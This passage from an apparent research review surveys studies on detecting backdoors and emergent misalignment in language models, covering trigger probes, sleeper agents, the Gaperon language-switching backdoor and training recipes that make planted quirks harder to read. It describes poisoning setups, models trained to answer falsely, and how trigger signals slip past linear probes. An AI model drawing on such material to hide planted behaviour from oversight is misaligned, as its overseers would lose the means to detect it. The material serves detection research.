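| Target phrase always directly after the trigger | 0.94 |
| Success rate of the backdoor | 0.82 |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| Batch size | 0.15 |
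| Length of the trigger | 0.14 |
| Learning rate | 0.08 |
| Share of poisoned data | 0.05 |
| Number of passes through the data | −0.12 |
| Length of the target phrase | −0.13 |

The position of the target phrase in the training examples mattered most by far. If it always came directly after the trigger, the average best AUROC was 99.8%. If it could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 86.5%. The success rate seems to matter mainly because it differs between these two groups, as its correlation with the AUROC within each group was only 0.48 and −0.20. The weak result for the share of poisoned data means little, because the experiments covered only 1% and 2%.

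The lower score in the second group may reflect how Reese and colleagues labeled the texts rather than a weaker trigger signal. They counted a triggered text as positive only if the target phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, and put the remaining triggered texts in the same class as the clean ones. A probe that detects only the trigger can't distinguish triggered texts that lead to the phrase from those that don't. If half of the texts contain the trigger and the phrase follows in 63% of those, a perfect trigger detector has an AUROC of 86.5%. In the first group, the phrase presumably followed almost every time, so a detector of the trigger and a detector of the coming phrase would have scored about the same. All the probed models had backdoors, so the study also can't show how well a probe for the same trigger would do in a clean model.

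Reese and colleagues also looked for a backdoor signal without using labels, in a smaller experiment on one clean and one poisoned question-answering model. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and checked which components were active on neutral words, such as years and city names. The texts contained the trigger, a harmless word in its place, or neither. In the poisoned model, the trigger changed which components were active, but so did the harmless word, so the researchers could not identify a component that belonged to the backdoor.

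## Whether planted triggers reuse the model's ordinary representations

Reese and colleagues could not find a component specific to the backdoor in their question-answering model. Their search may have been too weak, or no such component may have existed. Training on a trigger could build a separate pathway, which no ordinary input uses, from recognising the trigger to producing the answer. Or it could only connect the trigger to structure the model already had for other purposes.

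Whether a probe fitted to a planted trigger also works on a natural case depends on whether the trigger uses a separate pathway or existing structure. If the pathway is separate, the probe reads something we have no reason to expect in a model without the trigger. If the trigger activates existing structure, a model that acquired the behaviour another way may use the same structure, and the probe may work there too. But the probe will also respond to that structure's ordinary uses. For example, a probe that detects coming French text would catch a trigger that makes a model switch to French, but it would also flag every normal French conversation. A model can also use a separate pathway in some layers and shared structure in others, so it matters which layer the probe reads.

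### Triggered French and ordinary French

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French-English language models with harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. Three Latin words make a model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German. In one training sample, an English sentence about software for storing "large volumes" stops at the trigger and continues in French with "de données". Each poisoned sample appeared only once in training.

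These backdoors suit the question because the models also write French without a trigger, which gives researchers a natural version of the behaviour in the same network. The models acquired the backdoors during pretraining, so there is no base model without them to use for comparison. But comparing triggered French with ordinary French comes close to testing whether the same signal appears when something other than the trigger causes the behaviour.

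Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, made this comparison for attention heads in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They looked for trigger heads in three steps:

1. Run the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, made of Latin-like words with the same number of tokens as the real one.
2. Replace one head's output with its average output from runs with the real trigger.
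3. Measure how much more likely the first token of the French continuation becomes.

They found language heads in the same way but without triggers, by moving average outputs from runs on French passages into runs on the English versions. Then they took the ten strongest heads of each kind, $A$ and $B$, and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

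$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Across the three models, the set of ten heads for a trigger shared three to six heads with the set for its own language, giving overlap values from 0.18 (3/17) to 0.43 (6/14). The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

The shared heads also produce similar outputs for triggers and ordinary text. For the head with the strongest overlap in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output after a trigger with the average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The models use many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the poisoning probably didn't create those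 heads.

This overlap doesn't rule out a separate pathway for the trigger earlier in the network. In the 8B model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, near the end of a network with layers numbered 0 to 31. Any route to French text must end by making French words more likely, and both searches measured that effect, so they could find late shared heads even if the trigger's earlier pathway was separate.

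The ablation results are mixed as well. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger, but hardly affected French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have backup routes for French because they trained on so much of it. That is plausible, but the French results still don't show that these models need the shared heads.

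### A signal that the language probe misses

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model. They measured the average score the model gives to a set of French words minus the average score for a set of English words. Call this difference $LD$. A clean run includes the trigger, and a corrupt run has random noise in place of the trigger's tokens. Patching a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupt one gives

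$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

The median difference was about 5.5 in clean runs and −0.9 in corrupt ones, a gap of 6.4 points. A patch that raised a typical corrupt run to 3.1 would recover 4.0 of those points, or about 62%.

The signal passes through three stages, starting in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect. Reordering the trigger's three words usually had little effect. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its trained order, at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders, and 69.8% of the time when the words were fully reversed. Shuffling the individual tokens almost always stopped it from working.

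The signal stays in the residual stream at the last position through the middle layers, where no MLP adds to it. The MLP in the last layer then turns it into higher scores for French words, and patching that MLP alone recovers about 62% of the effect. The attention block in layer 17 has the next largest effect, 22%, but this varied so much between prompts that its role is unclear.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but in the middle stage, from layer 17 to layer 26, they surprisingly classified the triggered prompts as English. Yet replacing the activation at the last position with one from a run corrupted with noise stopped the switch to French, whichever layer the researchers chose. The noise often made the model write gibberish, so they repeated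 the test with common English words in place of the trigger's tokens. The replacement still removed about 95% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a part of activation space orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural language direction. The evidence for this orthogonality is much weaker than the evidence that the signal matters. In an appendix, they subtracted the English activation from the French one for each of 30 sentence pairs and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. The differences did so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, they write, there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to".

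Even with a stable axis, orthogonality would be weak evidence that the trigger bypasses the model's ordinary representations, because unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The probe's classification doesn't establish orthogonality, because the trigger could move an activation part of the way towards French without crossing the probe's decision boundary.

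The probe may be right to classify these prompts as English. A triggered prompt consists of English and three Latin words, and only the text that follows is French. The probe learned from sentences in which the text so far and the text to come were in the same language. Researchers could separate the two by training a probe on prompts where they differ, such as English requests for a French translation.

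The replacement test is more convincing, but it swaps the entire activation, including everything else the model has computed at that position. So it shows that the signal has to pass through that position, but not which direction carries it.

### How the two accounts fit together

Lasnier and colleagues describe a trigger that uses the model's ordinary mechanism for writing French, while Kulumba and colleagues describe one that bypasses it. The accounts mostly concern different layers. Both studies found that the model detects the trigger in early layers. The shared heads are most prominent near the output, shortly before the language probe starts to detect French again.

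The two studies also agree that late attention heads are not the main cause of the switch to French in the 8B model. Removing those heads had little effect, and Kulumba and colleagues found the largest contribution in the last MLP, which a search limited to attention heads would miss. One head in layer 17 stood out for both the French and the German trigger, and that layer's attention block had the second-largest effect in the other study.

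A third study by the same group, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), supports a division into stages. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models and looked for features that respond to triggered prompts but not to translation requests or ordinary pretraining text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 when the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. At layer 15 of the 8B model, they found features that scored 1.0 in the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, but only the residual-stream features gave them much control over the behaviour.

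In the strongest French run, removing the selected residual features reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Adding one feature to English prompts without a trigger produced French continuations 89% of the time. For German, removing features reduced the rate at which triggered prompts switched language from 92% to zero, but adding features in the same runs hardly ever produced German. In the final layer, the top French feature responded to French in general, and neither adding nor removing features had much effect.

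Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the triggers. These autoencoders still learned residual-stream features that could switch 91% of ordinary English prompts to French and 93% to German. But when the model ran on their reconstructed activations, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked. The reconstructions had lost the trigger's signal even though the autoencoders had learned directions for changing language.

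This is some of the best evidence that the trigger's signal differs from the ordinary one in the middle layers. It is not conclusive, because an autoencoder can lose a signal for other reasons and because Antoun and colleagues report the best results from a large search over settings.

The three studies suggest that the model has a separate detector for the trigger and carries a separate signal from it through much of the network, then writes French using its ordinary mechanisms. A probe fitted to triggered prompts in the middle layers would probably miss a model that switched to French for some other reason. A probe in the last layer would be more likely to catch that switch, but it would detect little more than that the model is about to write French.

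That division may not hold for other backdoors. Anthropic built its detectors from short yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", yet they found the sleeper agents' signal in the middle of the network, where the French-English probe missed the Gaperon trigger. The difference could have several causes, since the sleeper agents learned their backdoors in fine-tuning and had to recognise a kind of question as well as a trigger.

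### Truth in models trained to be wrong

Researchers can also plant a behaviour and probe for something else. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the error is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Asked whether 43 + 25 = 78, a model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob, because the real sum is 68. The researchers trained 96 models, one for each combination of 12 tasks and eight base models.

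"Bob" works as a trigger, but the probes are meant to detect whether a statement is true. Mallen and colleagues trained them only on prompts containing "Alice", where the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. On prompts containing "Bob", the two differ, so the researchers could see which one the probe had learned.

In the middle layers, the probes usually followed the truth. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between a probe that follows Bob's answers and one that follows the truth. In a harder test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best type reached an AUROC of 79%. That is about three quarters of the way from 53%, the score of a probe for Bob's answers, to 87%, the score of a probe for the truth in Alice's contexts. In later layers, the probes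 sometimes followed the model's output instead.

A quirky model therefore keeps a usable signal for truth even when its training makes it say something false. This signal is less likely to be an artifact of inserting the backdoor than one that tracks the trigger, because the probe is trained on examples without the trigger and the model has ordinary uses for the concept of truth. But the fine-tuning data included Alice's correct answers, which may have strengthened the signal or made it easier to read. A truth probe also can't detect a lie by itself, because someone has to compare its output with the model's answer. For insecure code, there may be no simple statement to test.

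Mallen and colleagues also detected the planted difference in the same models. They built an anomaly detector from the probes' outputs at every layer, using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behaviour. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 95%. A truth probe and an anomaly detector can therefore both work on the same model while detecting different signals.

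### Do different fine-tunes converge?

Emergent misalignment provides a test because the model misbehaves broadly without a trigger or any training on that broad misbehaviour. If models trained on different data develop the same internal signal, that signal is less likely to be a by-product of one dataset.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a difference of means to extract a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. The directions were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

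Later work supports at least part of this. Nadaf examined three models fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means that training shifted all the models' activations in the same direction, compared with 0.11 for random changes of matched size.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads shared by fine-tunes of a smaller model on the same three subjects. They ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model.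 Restoring random heads from the same layers reduced them much less.

In that experiment, Haseeb and Tahir measured the reductions on only nine prompts. The medical model had also written all the answers they used to compute the three directions, which could make the directions look more alike.

The shared structure may come from pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then checked which features became more active after fine-tuning on wrong advice. A "toxic persona" feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment.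 Because a reward gives a model much less information than a written example, they took this as a sign that training may draw on a representation the model already has.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for deception, manipulation and similar personas in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. This steering result is better evidence of reuse than a description from an autoencoder, because the feature affects the original model before any harmful fine-tuning. An autoencoder fitted to pretraining data describes every change in terms of features from that data, so it could miss a new direction.

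The strongest challenge to a universal direction comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They extended the comparison to training data in other formats, including insecure code and versions of the same advice rewritten as programming tasks. These are the average cosines between the resulting directions:

| Model | First training set | Second training set | Cosine |
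|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | The same medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The similarity was high between datasets in a conversational format and low or absent when one of them was code. Rewriting the medical advice without changing its content still produced a noticeably different direction. Part of the similarity between the earlier models may therefore have come from the style of their training data.

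Li and colleagues also tried to reduce misalignment in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. They did not include a random direction in the comparison, so the increase could reflect general disruption. Still, the result is clearly evidence against using one direction to fix every misaligned model.

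Li and colleagues measured how close each test prompt was to the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data produced more misaligned answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment across 12 settings. This pattern mostly disappeared or reversed when, instead of fine-tuning the original models, they told them to act evil or showed them examples of evil answers. They argue from this that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona.

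This doesn't rule out a shared persona structure that some fine-tunes use more than others. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf's persona directions for code overlapped strongly with those for the three advice subjects. A model can have this structure even if training on code mainly changes something else. Removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model while it generated answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may have had other causes, or the removal may have been incomplete.

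Whether a probe transfers from one model to another seems to depend at least as much on how similar their training sets are as on how similarly the models behave. A direction from a model trained on bad medical advice would probably work on one trained on bad financial advice, but Li and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it to work on one trained on insecure code. Small differences in the data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but differences in the length of the training answers explained most of the effect.

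## How the training recipe changes what can be read

The training recipe, meaning the choice of data, objective and stage of training, may affect whether a direction transfers from one model to another. It may also determine whether anyone can read a planted behaviour from the activations at all.

### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for signs of narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training examples share one subject or behaviour. They used model diffing, the comparison of a model with its base model to find what training changed. They ran 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through both models and recorded the activations at the middle layer. At token position $j$, the activation difference is

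$$\delta_j = h^{\text{ft}}_j - h^{\text{base}}_j$$

where "ft" marks the fine-tuned model. They averaged this difference over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. A text has barely begun by then, so the average mostly reflects what fine-tuning adds to any input. They turned the averages into words in three ways:

- The logit lens takes the model's own final step, which converts an activation into probabilities for the next token, and applies it directly to the difference.
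- Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the difference at the end of a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man". The prompt sets up a pattern of copying, so the model's next word tends to reflect what the inserted vector represents.
- Steering adds a multiple of the difference at every token while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests. The researchers searched for the largest multiple that still gave coherent text.

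One model learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Patchscope's top ten tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote something about "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms built from 7 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts that treat the falsehood as true. Six were emergently misaligned models trained on bad advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and the last was the cat model. The researchers gave the decoded words and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, but didn't hint at what the training was about. The agent could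 also send a limited number of prompts to the fine-tuned model and its base model. A second model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Evidence from activations | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required little detail. For a false-fact model, it was enough to identify the topic, such as cake baking, without identifying what the model had wrongly learned about cakes. Still, ten times as many prompts did not make up for the missing activations.

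Broad chat tuning on varied conversations left little or no trace of this kind, and fine-tuning for a specialist field fell in between. The researchers also compared some of the false-fact models with the raw pretrained model, so that the difference included the effects of chat tuning. The agent did about as well as before, so the trace of the narrow fine-tuning was still readable alongside a much broader change.

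### Overfitting to a shared subject

Minder and colleagues explain the trace as a form of overfitting. Every document in a cake-baking dataset is about baking cakes, so a model can reduce its error on all of them by making baking words slightly more likely everywhere, even at the first token. This would raise its error on text about other subjects, but the dataset contains none, so training doesn't discourage it.

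To test this, they undid the change along the trace and left the rest of the fine-tuned model's activation alone. At each token, the replacement activation is

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along it, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. Suppose $\bar\delta$ points along the first of two numbers. If the base model's activation is (1, 2) and the fine-tuned model's is (5, 3), the replacement is (1, 3). Ordinary ablation would give (0, 3), which also removes what the base model had there.

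They then measured the change in the loss $L$, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

$$\Delta = L(\tilde h) - L(h^{\text{ft}})$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the predictions got worse. If the trace is overfitting, $\Delta$ should be positive on the fine-tuning documents, where the trace improves predictions, and negative on ordinary web text, where it worsens them.

On the fine-tuning documents, the effect was clearly positive for false-fact models built on Qwen, Llama and Gemma. This is not strong evidence of overfitting, because undoing almost any useful result of fine-tuning would also raise the loss there. The web text is a better test. The effect on it was negative for Qwen and Llama, as the overfitting explanation predicts. For Gemma it was slightly positive, but about as large as the effect of the same replacement along unrelated directions. The researchers think fine-tuning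 moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring the base model's values along any direction does some damage. If so, the Gemma result on web text isn't evidence for or against overfitting.

The explanation also suggests a remedy, adding other subjects to the training data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in up to 80,000 web texts. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of the two, no agent's average grade was above 2. In Llama, the trace fell to the baseline at the lowest ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Qwen and Gemma lost less of what they had learned, though some relevant words never disappeared in Qwen. Training on fewer documents involved a similar trade-off. Some mixed models may therefore have been harder to read partly because they had learned less.

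### The same quirk made seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by making versions of a model that show the same behaviour about equally often. They chose three harmless quirks: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

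Six versions of each quirk were trained by fine-tuning a finished model. The training used transcripts of answers with the quirk, synthetic documents, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of one answer in a pair relative to the other. Each of these three was run with quirk data alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

For the seventh version, they reran the original DPO stage of OLMo2-1B, a small language model whose developers published its full training data. They included quirk examples among the 378,301 original pairs, and the changed or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of the total. This integrated version has no separate fine-tuning stage, so it comes closer to a model that picks up a habit from a few odd examples in its ordinary training data. With a second base model, repeated runs and alternative data, the collection came to 61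 organisms.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates. In the integrated OLMo models, the quirk appeared in about 31% of relevant answers for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 81% for submarines. Nearly all the other versions were within six percentage points of these rates. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

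Despite the matching, the versions differed widely in how easy they were to read. The integrated version came last or second to last in almost every comparison that used steering or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With the logit lens, the one exception was the Italian-food quirk. Retraining on the cake quirk with the data in a different order changed the scores much less than changing the recipe did, so the differences are unlikely to be noise.

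The choice of reference model could make a quirk harder to read in an integrated model. The researchers compared each organism with the model from which its training started, which for an integrated model is the checkpoint before the whole DPO stage. The activation difference therefore includes everything else that stage taught. But Minder and colleagues could still read their false-fact models when comparing them with the raw pretrained model, so a less closely matched reference doesn't always hide a trace.

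Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "students". For each one, they collected answers to prompts from an organism, or in some cases from a normal model instructed to show the quirk, and then fine-tuned a clean model from the other model family on those answers. The percentages below show how often an investigator who didn't know the quirk could identify it from the oracle's answers.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Identified with the oracle |
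|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all recipes | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Student of a transcript-trained model | 28.9% |
| Student of a document-trained model | 21.7% |
| Student of a model fine-tuned with DPO | 6.0% |
| Student of an integrated model | 4.8% |

Narrow fine-tuning alone may not explain why a quirk is readable. The students learned from transcripts in a separate final stage, as did some of the most readable organisms, and showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, yet it was harder to read in them. The researchers suggest that the original fine-tuning data had an unnatural style that left its own detectable traces in the activations, while a teacher's answers mostly resemble a language model's normal output. Another experiment also suggests that the data matters. When the researchers replaced the submarine examples adapted from existing datasets with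 wholly synthetic ones, the quirk became harder to read at the same rate of expression. They have not identified which features of the data are responsible.

### Does unrelated data hide the trace?

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to identify in this collection. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, it made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and changed little in the other four. The unrelated data was mixed in at a one-to-one ratio, ten times the share that had been enough to weaken the trace in the earlier experiments.

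Matching the quirks' strength could explain part of the disagreement. If unrelated data weakened a quirk, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to restore its strength, which may have restored the trace too. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Minder and colleagues saw the trace shrink considerably in Qwen and Gemma while the false facts weakened less.

The two groups also measured different things. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, made the comparison easier by applying a version of the earlier measure to 19 of the OLMo organisms. They had a language model judge which of the words from Patchscope were relevant to the quirk. Their score for activation naturalness is one minus the relevant share, so a model with no readable trace scores 1. In four of the eight comparisons, more than 1% of the words were relevant before mixing:

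| Quirk | Training | Relevant words, quirk data only | Relevant words, with unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | Synthetic documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Italian food | DPO | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Italian food | Synthetic documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Submarines | Transcripts | 3.1% | 0.2% |

By this measure, unrelated data removed nearly all of the trace in three cases and none of it in the case where the trace was strongest. That exception, which involved false facts about cakes, is a problem for the overfitting explanation, because Minder and colleagues had used unrelated data to dilute the trace of such facts in other models. Both studies took their unrelated texts from the same web collection, so the source of the texts probably doesn't explain the different results.

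Unrelated training data can also introduce detectable differences of its own. Wang and colleagues trained a further set of models to make biased medical decisions, with and without added chat data. In all six comparisons, the chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning texts used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without another reason to do so, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trained behaviour.

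The advice differs partly because the medical models had almost no trace to remove. Without any chat data, their activation naturalness was at least 0.989, although their training was narrow. This may be because the training counted errors only on the chosen answer, not on the words of the medical question, so making medical words more likely everywhere would not have helped. If so, the result fits the overfitting account, and a shared subject leaves a readable trace mainly when the model has to produce text about it.

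### More natural models were sometimes easier to read

If artifacts of training are what make organisms readable, those that stay closest to their base model should be the hardest to read. Wang and colleagues tested this with three further measures. The first two are accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the quality of chat answers, both as a fraction of the base model's score and capped at 1. The third is the naturalness of written reasoning. A language model sees reasoning from the organism and the base model on the same maths problems, then guesses which of them wrote a new example. If it is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the score is

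$$\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big)$$

Guessing at chance gives a score of 1, and 60% accuracy gives 0.8.

Among the 19 OLMo organisms, those that scored higher on knowledge, chat quality and reasoning were easier to read with the logit lens. The rank correlations were 0.76, 0.61 and 0.58 respectively, after subtracting each quirk's average. The simple view of artifacts predicts the opposite.

However, these correlations hold only when the logit lens is applied to an organism's raw activations. When the researchers applied it to activation differences, the correlation with knowledge fell to 0.16 and the correlation with chat quality fell to 0.01. None of the measures had a statistically reliable relationship with the success of activation oracles. Activation naturalness, the most direct measure of a readable artifact, had a correlation of 0.01 with the raw logit lens. The finding is good evidence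 that a damaged model isn't always easier to read, but it doesn't show that artifacts in the activation difference are harmless.

Most of the correlation between general ability and legibility comes from the training objective. A randomly chosen DPO organism had a 90% chance of ranking higher on knowledge than one trained by imitation, and a 96% chance of ranking higher on the logit-lens score. The two groups differ in many ways, so general ability may have no direct effect on legibility.

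In the three submarine models trained with DPO, the logit lens gave words such as "Cruiser" and "Mines", and the fragment "/sub" appeared at 6 to 12 token positions. In the two submarine models trained on transcripts, it gave only "ships", "defenders" and "Buccane", once each. Those three also appeared in every DPO model, which suggests that some supposedly relevant words come from the base model or the test text rather than the quirk. Even in the highest-scoring model, the relevant words received less than 0.1% of the probability.

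That highest-scoring model was the integrated one, which had been among the hardest to read with oracles and steering. So whether a quirk can be read depends on the method as well as the model. Szablewski and colleagues found something similar with the Italian-food quirk. The oracles' success varied greatly between training recipes when they read activation differences, but was about the same for every recipe when they read raw activations.

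Such correlations can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues examined a second set of models, 80 from a collection called Pando, each with a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Agents recovered the rules more often from models with better general abilities, but so did an agent that saw only ten of each model's decisions and had no information about its activations or general abilities. The researchers traced this to the complexity of the rules, since a simple rule is easier to guess and does less damage to the model during training. Once they controlled for complexity, the correlations nearly vanished.

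To avoid the problem, they retrained all 80 models with DPO on the same rules and compared each model with its earlier version. The logit lens tended to become more useful in the models that gained most in knowledge and chat quality. Changes in all four scores explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what the rule's depth explained. Of the nine methods tested, only one other, a circuit-tracing technique, showed a significant link, and that link was less robust.

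In the medical models, the relationship between retained ability and legibility had no consistent direction. Their biases were to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to treat young patients aggressively and to give Asian patients low doses. The researchers read them with the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. Models with the gender bias that kept more of their chat quality showed fewer relevant words (correlation −0.40), while models with the race bias that kept more of their medical accuracy showed more (0.49). Wang and colleagues call the link between their measures and legibility correlational.

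### Damage that has nothing to do with the behaviour

Other collections of model organisms also have side effects. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, tested organisms from three published projects. Most kept their scores on standard knowledge tests, but followed instructions less well and had less coherent preferences than their base models. Some trained on synthetic documents also repeated material from those documents in unrelated answers. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training data. In a sample of 300 of these completions, the mention was unrelated to the prompt in 41%. An investigator could notice such a model without looking at its activations.

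Some readers thought that "fried" was too strong. The note also reported that one model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of the developers replied that they had deliberately trained these models in a format without reasoning, which probably explains the drop. Another reader argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow instructions less exactly, and that the results mostly show that the quirks are more prominent than a good auditing test needs. The repeated training documents are harder to explain in these ways. Independent researchers added that they had found similar leaks in many public organisms, including some with backdoors, by looking for text to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does.

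Arcadia Alignment distinguish realistic behaviour from realistic training in model organisms. An organism's behaviour is realistic if, apart from the unwanted property, it could pass for a model that someone would deploy. Its training is realistic if the unwanted property could arise in a plausible development process. Improving one need not improve the other. Wang and colleagues, for example, averaged the weights of a biased model with those of its base model. When the biased model made up 80% of the average, the bias appeared as often as before, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the base model's levels. The averaged model behaves more realistically, but a model would not acquire a bias by accident in this way. The integrated OLMo models are a better test of whether a behaviour acquired in another way would leave the same signal, although their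 builders still chose the quirk and wrote the examples.

### Quirks are not triggers

Despite the disagreements, there is good evidence that a behaviour can be much easier to read in one model than in another that shows it equally often. Mixing the quirk's data into earlier training, or training on another model's answers, often makes the quirk harder to read. No study has found a rule that predicts a recipe's effect across quirks, base models and methods. Much of the evidence also comes from harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters.

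The implications for sleeper agents are less clear, because most of these organisms have no trigger in the usual sense. Szablewski and colleagues use "trigger" for the topic that brings out a quirk, such as food, but the base model already represents such topics. The medical models are closer to backdoored ones, since their training contrasted patients who have the chosen characteristic with patients who don't. But the researchers measured how well an investigator could name the bias, and did not measure how well a probe could separate the two groups of prompts.

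The trace that training leaves on unrelated text is a vector added to every activation, whereas a trigger separates the activations of some prompts from those of others. The trace can reveal the subject of the training, but it can't help a probe predict which prompts will lead to bad behaviour.

Adding unrelated text to the training data can reduce the constant trace in a model's activations, but it may not affect a signal that appears only with a trigger. A model that adds baking words everywhere has a higher error on unrelated text, so training on that text reduces the habit. A shift that appears only with the trigger doesn't raise this error, because the unrelated text doesn't contain the trigger. The sleeper agents' training already included many examples of normal behaviour, and their activations still separated cleanly between triggered and untriggered prompts. Adding more ordinary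 data to a backdoor's training set could therefore make the model look more natural by every measure in these studies without narrowing that separation.

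## Control experiments that separate the explanations

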